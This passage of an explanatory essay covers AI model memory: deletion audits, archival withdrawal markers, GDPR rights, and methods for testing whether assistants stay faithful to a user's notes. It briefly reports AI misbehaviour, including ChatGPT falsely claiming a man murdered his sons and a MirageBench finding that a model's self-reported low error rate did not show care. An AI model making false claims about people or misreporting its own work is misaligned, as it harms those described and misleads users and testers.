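ChatGPT's answers still included one invented person's ulcerative colitis and a work visa, which it is unlikely to have guessed. Copilot's result is puzzling because the same procedure lowered its rate from 33.3% to 1.9% in the accounts with pasted text, so deletion seems to have worked on one set of accounts and failed on the other. The companies may also need more than 48 hours to remove everything. The audit can't show whether a deletion was slow or incomplete, and a user who checks after two days and still gets an answer about their illness can't tell either.

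### Leaving a mark where a record was

Maya's right to delete her notes comes before an archivist's wish to keep them intact, but deleting one note can make the others misleading. Suppose Maya deletes "Allergy test negative" because she doesn't want medical results on her phone, but overlooks the earlier note about the rash. Her notes now contain a doctor's suspicion of a penicillin allergy and nothing to contradict it. A summary faithful to these notes, all of them authentic, would wrongly suggest that she may be allergic to penicillin.

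When staff at the US National Archives remove a restricted document from a file, they put a withdrawal sheet in its place so that readers know the file is incomplete and don't mistake the gap for evidence that nothing happened. ISO 15489 does the same for business records by requiring that deletions leave a trace.

Withdrawal sheets often give a document's date and subject. For Maya's health notes, the subject would give away too much, and even a date could reveal a visit to a clinic. A marker reading only "One later note removed by Maya" would be enough to make an assistant cautious about the February suspicion. Software could also use it to find and withdraw the entries that depended on the missing note.

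The "[REDACTED]" marker in the experiment by Chen and colleagues worked in roughly this way, and the models didn't reconstruct the codes from the surrounding text. Gemini left more of a trace. After Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer give the number of cats but still had a record of a memory change concerning cats. That trace is harmless, but a record of the request "Remove the fact that I was pregnant" would reveal the pregnancy, so software has to delete the user's instruction along with the entry.

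Maya should also be able to leave no marker at all. Archivists have a duty to future readers, who can't ask what is missing, but Maya is usually the only reader of her notes. The best default is probably a marker without content that only she can see, and that she can also delete. Before she deletes it, the assistant can at least warn her that the note about the rash will be left with no sign that anything was removed.

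### Accuracy and erasure in EU law

In the EU, Maya can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law under which volunteers obtained the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues studied. It applies to the company that stores and processes her notes, even though it exempts her own use of them for purely private purposes.

Several articles of the GDPR apply to an assistant's memory. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their data, which might contain more than a memory page does. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own, much as an archivist places a note beside a record without changing it. Article 17 lets them have data erased, for example when the company no longer needs it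 or when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. The company normally has a month to respond to these requests.

Article 17 has exceptions, including one for archives that serve the public interest. A company that runs an assistant would have trouble using that exception to refuse Maya's request, since her notes about Tom are not a public archive.

Whether a record is accurate depends on its purpose. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. But it added that Nowak couldn't use the right to correction to improve his wrong answers, because the script was meant to record what he knew on the day of the exam, and it did that accurately.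 It would have been inaccurate if, say, someone had mixed up two candidates' papers.

The court's reasoning resembles the distinction between an authentic record and a true one. If Maya wrote "Allergy test negative" by mistake, the note is still an accurate record of what she wrote. But if an assistant used the note to make an entry for choosing restaurants or warning doctors, that entry would be inaccurate for its purpose. She could then demand that the entry be corrected and leave the note as it was. In March 2025 the court again judged accuracy by purpose, in a case about a refugee listed under the wrong gender in a Hungarian register. It also accepted that an authority may ask for reasonable evidence before correcting a record.

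An inference about Maya counts as her personal data if it relates to her, so "Maya is anxious" should fall under the same rights as her address. The inference is harder to challenge, because she can prove her address but would struggle to prove that she isn't anxious. Under guidance from the British data protection regulator, which applies very similar rules, a recorded opinion is hard to call inaccurate if the record clearly shows that it is an opinion and whose it is. A bare "Maya is anxious" doesn't meet that condition, but "The assistant guessed from two notes that Maya may be anxious" might, in which case Maya would do better to ask for erasure than for correction.

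The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law protects people poorly against inferences about them, partly because an earlier judgment had treated a legal analysis of someone's case as not being their personal data. They proposed a right to reasonable inferences that would require companies to justify high-risk conclusions about a person before using them. Xie and colleagues cite the article as their reason for including inferred facts among the requests to forget.

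Tom has rights too, because "Tom still owes Maya £150" is information about him. If he asked the company to erase it, the company would have to weigh his request against Maya's interest in her own records. She could reasonably say that a lender may write down a debt. Keeping "Tom is unreliable" would be much harder to defend, because the notes don't support it.

An assistant can make false claims about a person even without any personal memory to draw on. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and included correct details such as his home town. OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search the web when answering such questions, and the false story stopped appearing. Noyb objected that the false information might still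 be in the model, where Holmen could neither see nor correct it.

In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the British regulator warns that correcting or erasing information a model has learned "may not be possible without retraining the model". Companies can't easily make that argument about an assistant's memory, which is text stored outside the model. They can find that text, show it to the person it describes and delete it, if they have kept track of the copies. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose everything about a user that can influence later answers, and to count a deletion only if the information no longer turns up in any of those answers.

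## How to test whether an assistant is faithful to someone's records

Asking an assistant questions and counting the right answers is a weak way to measure faithfulness, although most memory tests work this way. Suppose a developer, a regulator or Maya herself tests an assistant that has stored "Maya is allergic to penicillin" by asking which drug Dr Osei was worried about. The assistant answers "penicillin" and passes, even though its entry leaves out the negative test result.

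A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, and different failures need different fixes. If the assistant says Tom has repaid the loan, it may never have stored the £400, or it may have had both notes in its prompt and subtracted wrongly.

### Testing the store as well as the answers

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) measured how often an assistant answers correctly even though its stored memories are faulty. Spencer's software first drew up a timeline of facts about an invented person, so the correct answers were set before a language model wrote chats and emails containing those facts. A judging model compared the stored memories with the timeline and separately scored answers to questions about the same facts.

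When a fact was distorted or missing in memory, the systems answered the question about it wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they had stored it properly. They still answered about three quarters of the questions about badly stored facts correctly, so a test of answers alone would have missed those faults. Some of these questions probably didn't depend on the damaged detail, such as a date or a reason, but a later question might. The same model graded the memories and the answers, so shared grading errors could explain part of the difference in error rates.

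Other tests examine the store directly, as HaluMem does for extraction and updating. *EvalMem* (2026) also checks it for false entries that could lead a model to invent an answer where none exists. The simplest measure in *WhenLoss* (2026) is the share of names, dates and numbers from the correct answers that appear word for word in memory, which can be counted without a judge. Summaries by a language model kept 55% of them. The paper's own method kept 70%, but only 60% were still there after retrieval. For Maya's notes, this measure would detect that "250" was missing, but it would miss the loss of a qualifier such as "maybe".

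Researchers disagree about which step fails most. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, asked 13 memory configurations repeated questions about the same facts and concluded that they had more trouble using evidence than finding it. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple search reached the right conversation for 279, but the system under test had answered only 59 of those correctly. However, the search covered the original conversations, not what each system had stored. If a system such as Mem0 never stored a fact, this analysis would still count the error as a failure to use evidence. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) traced five in six failures to facts that never reached the model, but its agent had very little room for memory. The step that fails most probably depends on the system, which is a good reason to test every step.

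The choice of questions also affects how safe an assistant looks. Mem0 declined 99.3% of questions about things the user had never mentioned. But when a question contained an assumption that the user's history contradicted, Mem0 corrected it only 14.6% of the time and mostly declined to answer. Maya would need the correction if she asked which antibiotics to avoid "since my penicillin test was positive".

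Tests of final answers are still necessary because a model can misuse accurate memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models lists of memories. The median failure rate was 53% in cases designed to make a model bring up an irrelevant memory, and 97% in cases where a stored belief could bias its answer. They searched for cases likely to cause failures, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Their benchmark also assumes the memories are accurate, so it can't detect an unfaithful entry.

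### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure

Developers often compare memory systems on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo's invented conversations run to about 35 sessions and 20,000 tokens each. Its questions fall into five groups, according to *MedMemoryBench* (2026): single facts, several facts combined, time, open-domain reasoning, and adversarial questions. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), developers usually leave out the adversarial group, which reduces the total from 1,986 questions to 1,540. This makes LoCoMo less useful for testing faithfulness, because questions meant to trick a system are good at exposing invented answers.

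LongMemEval has 500 questions in six categories, which *Memanto* (2026) lists as facts about the user, the assistant's earlier replies, preferences, updated facts, time, and information spread over several sessions. Each question follows a history of more than 100,000 tokens in the smaller version and over a million in the larger one. Both benchmarks score only the answers, so a system can do well without anyone checking what it has stored.

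In 2026, several researchers criticized the benchmarks, starting with their length. Current models can read all of a LoCoMo conversation at once, and most can read the smaller LongMemEval histories too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, propose checking whether a benchmark requires memory at all with

Δ = Score(memory system) − Score(full history in the prompt).

They consider a benchmark meaningful only if Δ is well above zero. That makes sense for deciding whether a memory system is worth having. For faithfulness, a negative Δ is also informative, because it can mean the system lost something the full history contained. An assistant can also distort records short enough to fit into any prompt, such as Maya's six notes.

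The scoring is a more serious problem. The original LoCoMo measure is F1, the same word-overlap score as in the EMBER tests. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and R the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "not allergic to penicillin" and the assistant answers "allergic to penicillin". All three words of the answer appear in the reference, so precision is 1 and recall is 3/4, which gives this dangerous answer an F1 score of 0.86. Jiang and colleagues give an example with the same score, and another in which "2 PM" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference, "14:00".

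A judging model avoids those mistakes but can make others. For *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions and gave it to the usual judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge caught about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted 62.81% of answers that stayed on the right topic and missed the specifics. Such a judge might well accept "has dietary preferences" as an answer about Maya's peanut allergy.

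The audit also found 99 errors in the answer key, or 6.4%. For one question, the key's answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only "this beauty" and a picture caption about a red sports car. A system could match the key only by inferring more than the conversation supports. Another 24 questions credit a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that tracked speakers correctly would lose points. The auditor develops its own memory system, but has published all 99 errors for others to check.

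Scores also depend heavily on the underlying model. When Jiang and colleagues switched the memory system Nemori from GPT-4o mini to a small Qwen model, its score fell from 0.781 to 0.447. Changing only the judge's instructions moved Nemori's score with GPT-4o mini between 0.602 and 0.781, though the ranking of the five systems they compared hardly changed.

However, rankings can change with the length of the history. Spencer tested the same six invented users after three, six and nine weeks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

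| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a size limit | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Graph that keeps everything, with sources | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Both combined | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |

The summary did best at first, then lost old facts as it ran out of room. Its score on questions about the earliest material fell from 96.3% to 72.2%. Spencer designed the combined system and released it as software, and the test covered only six users, but the graph also overtook the summary under a second judge from another company. *MemDerive* (2026) likewise found that rankings on existing benchmarks didn't predict results on its own questions, which require combining records that change over time. Four memory systems answered 30% to 48% of those questions correctly, while plain keyword search answered 58%.

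In one of Spencer's failures, which could have happened to Maya, a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold. The update worked as designed, so a test that only checked whether new facts replace old ones would have counted it as a success.

### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-level checking compares an assistant's output directly with the records. A tester splits the output into separate claims, looks for the passages that bear on each one, and grades the support. The basic score is

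precision = N_supported / N_claims.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses four tools of this kind, FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact, to check whether summaries are true according to external sources of knowledge. To test faithfulness, the tester has to compare the claims with Maya's notes instead, and no outside source would mention Tom's £250 anyway.

A test for personal records should accept calculations whose inputs are all in the notes, and honest statements that the notes don't cover something. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tried RAGAS, a standard faithfulness tool, on 20 answers. RAGAS found a fault in all of them, including five that the author considered clean, because it counts arithmetic and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It would probably reject "Tom owes £150", since neither note contains that number.

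Splitting can also go too far. Maya wrote "Leaning towards quitting. Tired." An assistant might store "Maya is leaning towards quitting because she is tired". Each half matches the note, but "because" is the assistant's addition. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, therefore list everything that must hold for a memory m to be supported, including causes, times and whether an event has happened yet. With O(m) for that list and E for the evidence,

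Y(m, E) = 1 only if E supports every item o in O(m).

In one example from the data, a woman hoped to start a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The memory system recorded that she was already building the academy with her friends' support.

Checking only the separate facts in a memory missed most unsupported connections. With a Qwen model as the checker, this method caught 16.5% of them, compared with 60.8% when the model judged the whole memory at once. With a Gemma model, the figures were 0% and 93.7%. Adding to the checklist can also make a checker reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao added four more true requirements, the share of valid memories that Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

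If the output links to its sources, a tester can check those links too. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their linked passages, and citation precision is the share of links that contribute to that support. If "Tom owes £150" links only to the July payment, the claim fails on recall because the reader can't see the £400. If the claim links to both notes about Tom and to the peanut note, recall is 100% but precision is 2/3.

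Liu and Zhao checked 400 memories from two benchmarks and found that the links to earlier conversations were insufficient for 42.5% of memories from one and 51% from the other. When they searched the conversations more widely, they found support for about 60% of these, but roughly a fifth of all the memories remained unsupported. A tester who followed only the links would have called many faithful memories false, so support and linking need separate scores.

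### How far to trust an AI judge

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a language model as the judge. The judge has to see the original records. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on labeled claims, using a score on which 50% is chance. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source text and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge without the source did worse than the cheapest with it.

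In another test, judges who saw only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors they found with the full text. This shortcut is risky with personal notes, because a similarity search could miss a note that refutes a claim, such as a negative allergy test.

On clear factual questions, good AI judges agree with people fairly well. *DocScope* (2026) measured agreement with human labels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. The best judge scored 0.88, and four others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.77 to 0.79. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with a person on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the worst on up to 29%. People also disagree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 87.8% of the claims they both checked. GPT-5.2 was stricter about overstatement than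 one of the annotators and flagged 12 claims that person had accepted.

A judge with a 10% error rate is tolerable when the assistant's mistakes are frequent, but not when they are rare. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and 5 are unfaithful. On average, the judge would catch 4.5 of those and wrongly flag 9.5 of the other 95, so about two thirds of the claims it flagged would be faithful.

AI judges may also miss more of a strong model's mistakes. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), models turned database entries into sentences, and two AI judges checked whether the sentences were faithful to the entries. Each judge caught 11 of the 14 errors by T5-Large, an old model. One judge caught only 1 of the 9 errors by Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much stronger model, and the other caught none. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that AI judges can be least useful for testing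 the best assistants.

The subtle changes that matter in personal notes seem especially hard to detect. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) had people mark errors in 192 summaries of conversations, such as turns in the wrong order or words credited to the wrong speaker. In 20.8% of the summaries, something a speaker had merely said appeared as fact. AI judges were only moderately good at finding the marked errors. In Liu and Zhao's tests, three mid-sized models accepted 59% to 90% of unsupported memories, depending on the model and the checking method.

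The choice of judge can change a test's conclusion. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. The stronger model found many more added claims, and the comparison between the two models under test gave a different result. Using the assistant's own model as the judge is even riskier, because in MirageBench a low self-reported error rate was not evidence that a model had been careful.

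Testers can check a judge before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes some edits that should change a judge's decision and others that shouldn't. For Maya's notes, changing "250" to "350" or deleting "maybe" should lower the grade, while rewriting "Tom paid 250" as "Tom gave back 250" should not. If the judge misses the deleted "maybe", a person has to grade certainty.

### Eight measurements from archival norms

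Archivists' rules suggest what to measure besides how well the records support each claim. The proposed plan below combines those rules with methods from the studies above. Nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

| Property | Measurement | Archival norm |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Share of claims that the source records, taken together, fully support | Reliability |
| Retention | Share of critical facts, listed before the test, that survive with their meaning intact | Documented reproduction |
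| Certainty | Share of tentative statements used in the output that are still equally tentative | Reliability |
| Attribution | Share of claims from other people, or from the assistant's own reasoning, that identify their source | Separate makers |
| Order and dates | Share of time-dependent claims that show the right date and agree with the latest relevant note | Original order |
| Unaltered originals | Share of source records that are identical before and after the test, character for character | Integrity |
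| Traceability | Share of claims with links to every note they depend on | Archival bond |
| Correction | Share of dependent entries that the software updates or withdraws after the owner changes or deletes a note | Traceable changes |

Testers should keep the scores separate, because an average would let an assistant make up for losing the record of a peanut allergy by getting many email preferences right. Keeping the originals unaltered should be pass-or-fail, because an assistant has no reason to change any character in them when it summarizes. If the task is to reorganize files, testers can use the round-trip method instead.

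The owner should write the list of critical facts before seeing any output, since a fluent summary could influence which facts they choose. The test also needs a length limit, because otherwise an assistant could get top marks for support, retention and certainty by copying out every note.

To test how the assistant handles corrections, Maya could change the loan from £400 to £450. Every entry about the debt should then show £200, including those in profiles and search indexes, and unrelated entries should stay the same. After she deletes a note, the tester should search every layer of the memory for its content and ask the assistant about it indirectly.

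A few successful trials are weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. Spencer points out that a system with no failures on 14 independent questions could still fail on up to about 19% of such questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, it takes about 300 trials with no omissions to show that an assistant omits a severe allergy less than 1% of the time.

### One summary of Maya's notes, scored

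Suppose an assistant summarizes the six notes like this:

> Allergic to penicillin; has dietary preferences; wants to quit; Tom owes £150; struggles with money.

A tester who compares the five claims with all the notes would grade them as follows.

| Claim | What the notes contain | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | A doctor's "maybe", then a negative allergy test | Contradicted |
| Has dietary preferences | A severe peanut allergy | Partly supported |
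| Wants to quit | A leaning, with the decision put off | Partly supported |
| Tom owes £150 | A £400 loan and a payment of 250 | Supported |
| Struggles with money | Nothing about Maya's finances beyond the loan | Unsupported |

Assuming the 250 is in pounds, only the claim about the debt is fully supported, so strict precision is 1/5, or 20%. Giving half marks to the two partly supported claims would double the score to 40% without making the summary any safer, so testers should publish their grading rule with the score.

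The critical facts are that the peanut allergy is severe, the allergy test was negative, and Maya had put off her decision. None of them is kept, so retention is 0/3.

The summary also fails the other measurements that apply to it:

- **Certainty: 0/2.** "Maybe allergy" and "leaning towards quitting" have both become firm.
- **Attribution: 0/3.** Dr Osei's suspicion appears without Dr Osei, and nothing marks the debt or the money problems as the assistant's own conclusions.
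- **Order and dates: 0/3.** The claims about penicillin, quitting and the debt all depend on when Maya wrote the notes, and none has a date.
- **Traceability: 0/5.** There are no links.

The tester would need a copy of the notes from before the test to check whether the assistant left the originals unaltered. To score how the assistant handles corrections, the tester would need to run the test again after Maya had changed something.

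The lack of space is no excuse. The summary has 15 words, and so does this one:

> Severe peanut allergy; February allergy test negative; March decision on quitting deferred; Tom owes £150.

All four claims in the output have support, and all three critical facts survive, but the output still has no links and no date for the debt. It also has a fault that none of the eight measurements would detect. The negative test now comes right after the peanut allergy, so a reader could think Maya isn't allergic to peanuts. Naming penicillin would help, although the second note doesn't name it. After the parts are graded, someone should read the whole output, preferably someone who hasn't seen the notes.

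### What the measurements would miss

Most evidence on memory systems comes from the records of invented people, but real notes are full of fragments that only the owner understands. For example, no judge could tell from the six notes what Maya was thinking of quitting. Owners also have good reasons not to share real notes. Maya could run the test on her own computer and publish only the scores, but then nobody else could check the grading.

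The list of critical facts also depends on the person. Ramnath and colleagues likewise say that the information a summary must include varies from user to user. A doctor would put the peanut allergy first, but Maya already knows about it and might care more about the £150 if her rent is due. She may not be able to predict which facts she will need, and if the assistant loses one that isn't on the list, the retention score won't change.

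A test that lasts an afternoon also can't show what happens over years. Liu and Zhao tracked memories as a Gemma model repeatedly rewrote them. At first, 8.4% had the wrong timing and 15.8% had the wrong certainty, such as a plan recorded as something that had happened. By the fourth round, the figures were 69.7% and 78.1%. The memories differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Spencer's nine weeks are long for a memory benchmark, but people often keep notes for years. The products may also change during a longer study. ChatGPT and Claude both changed how their memory works in the summer of 2026, so a test of either that began in the spring would have ended on a different system.
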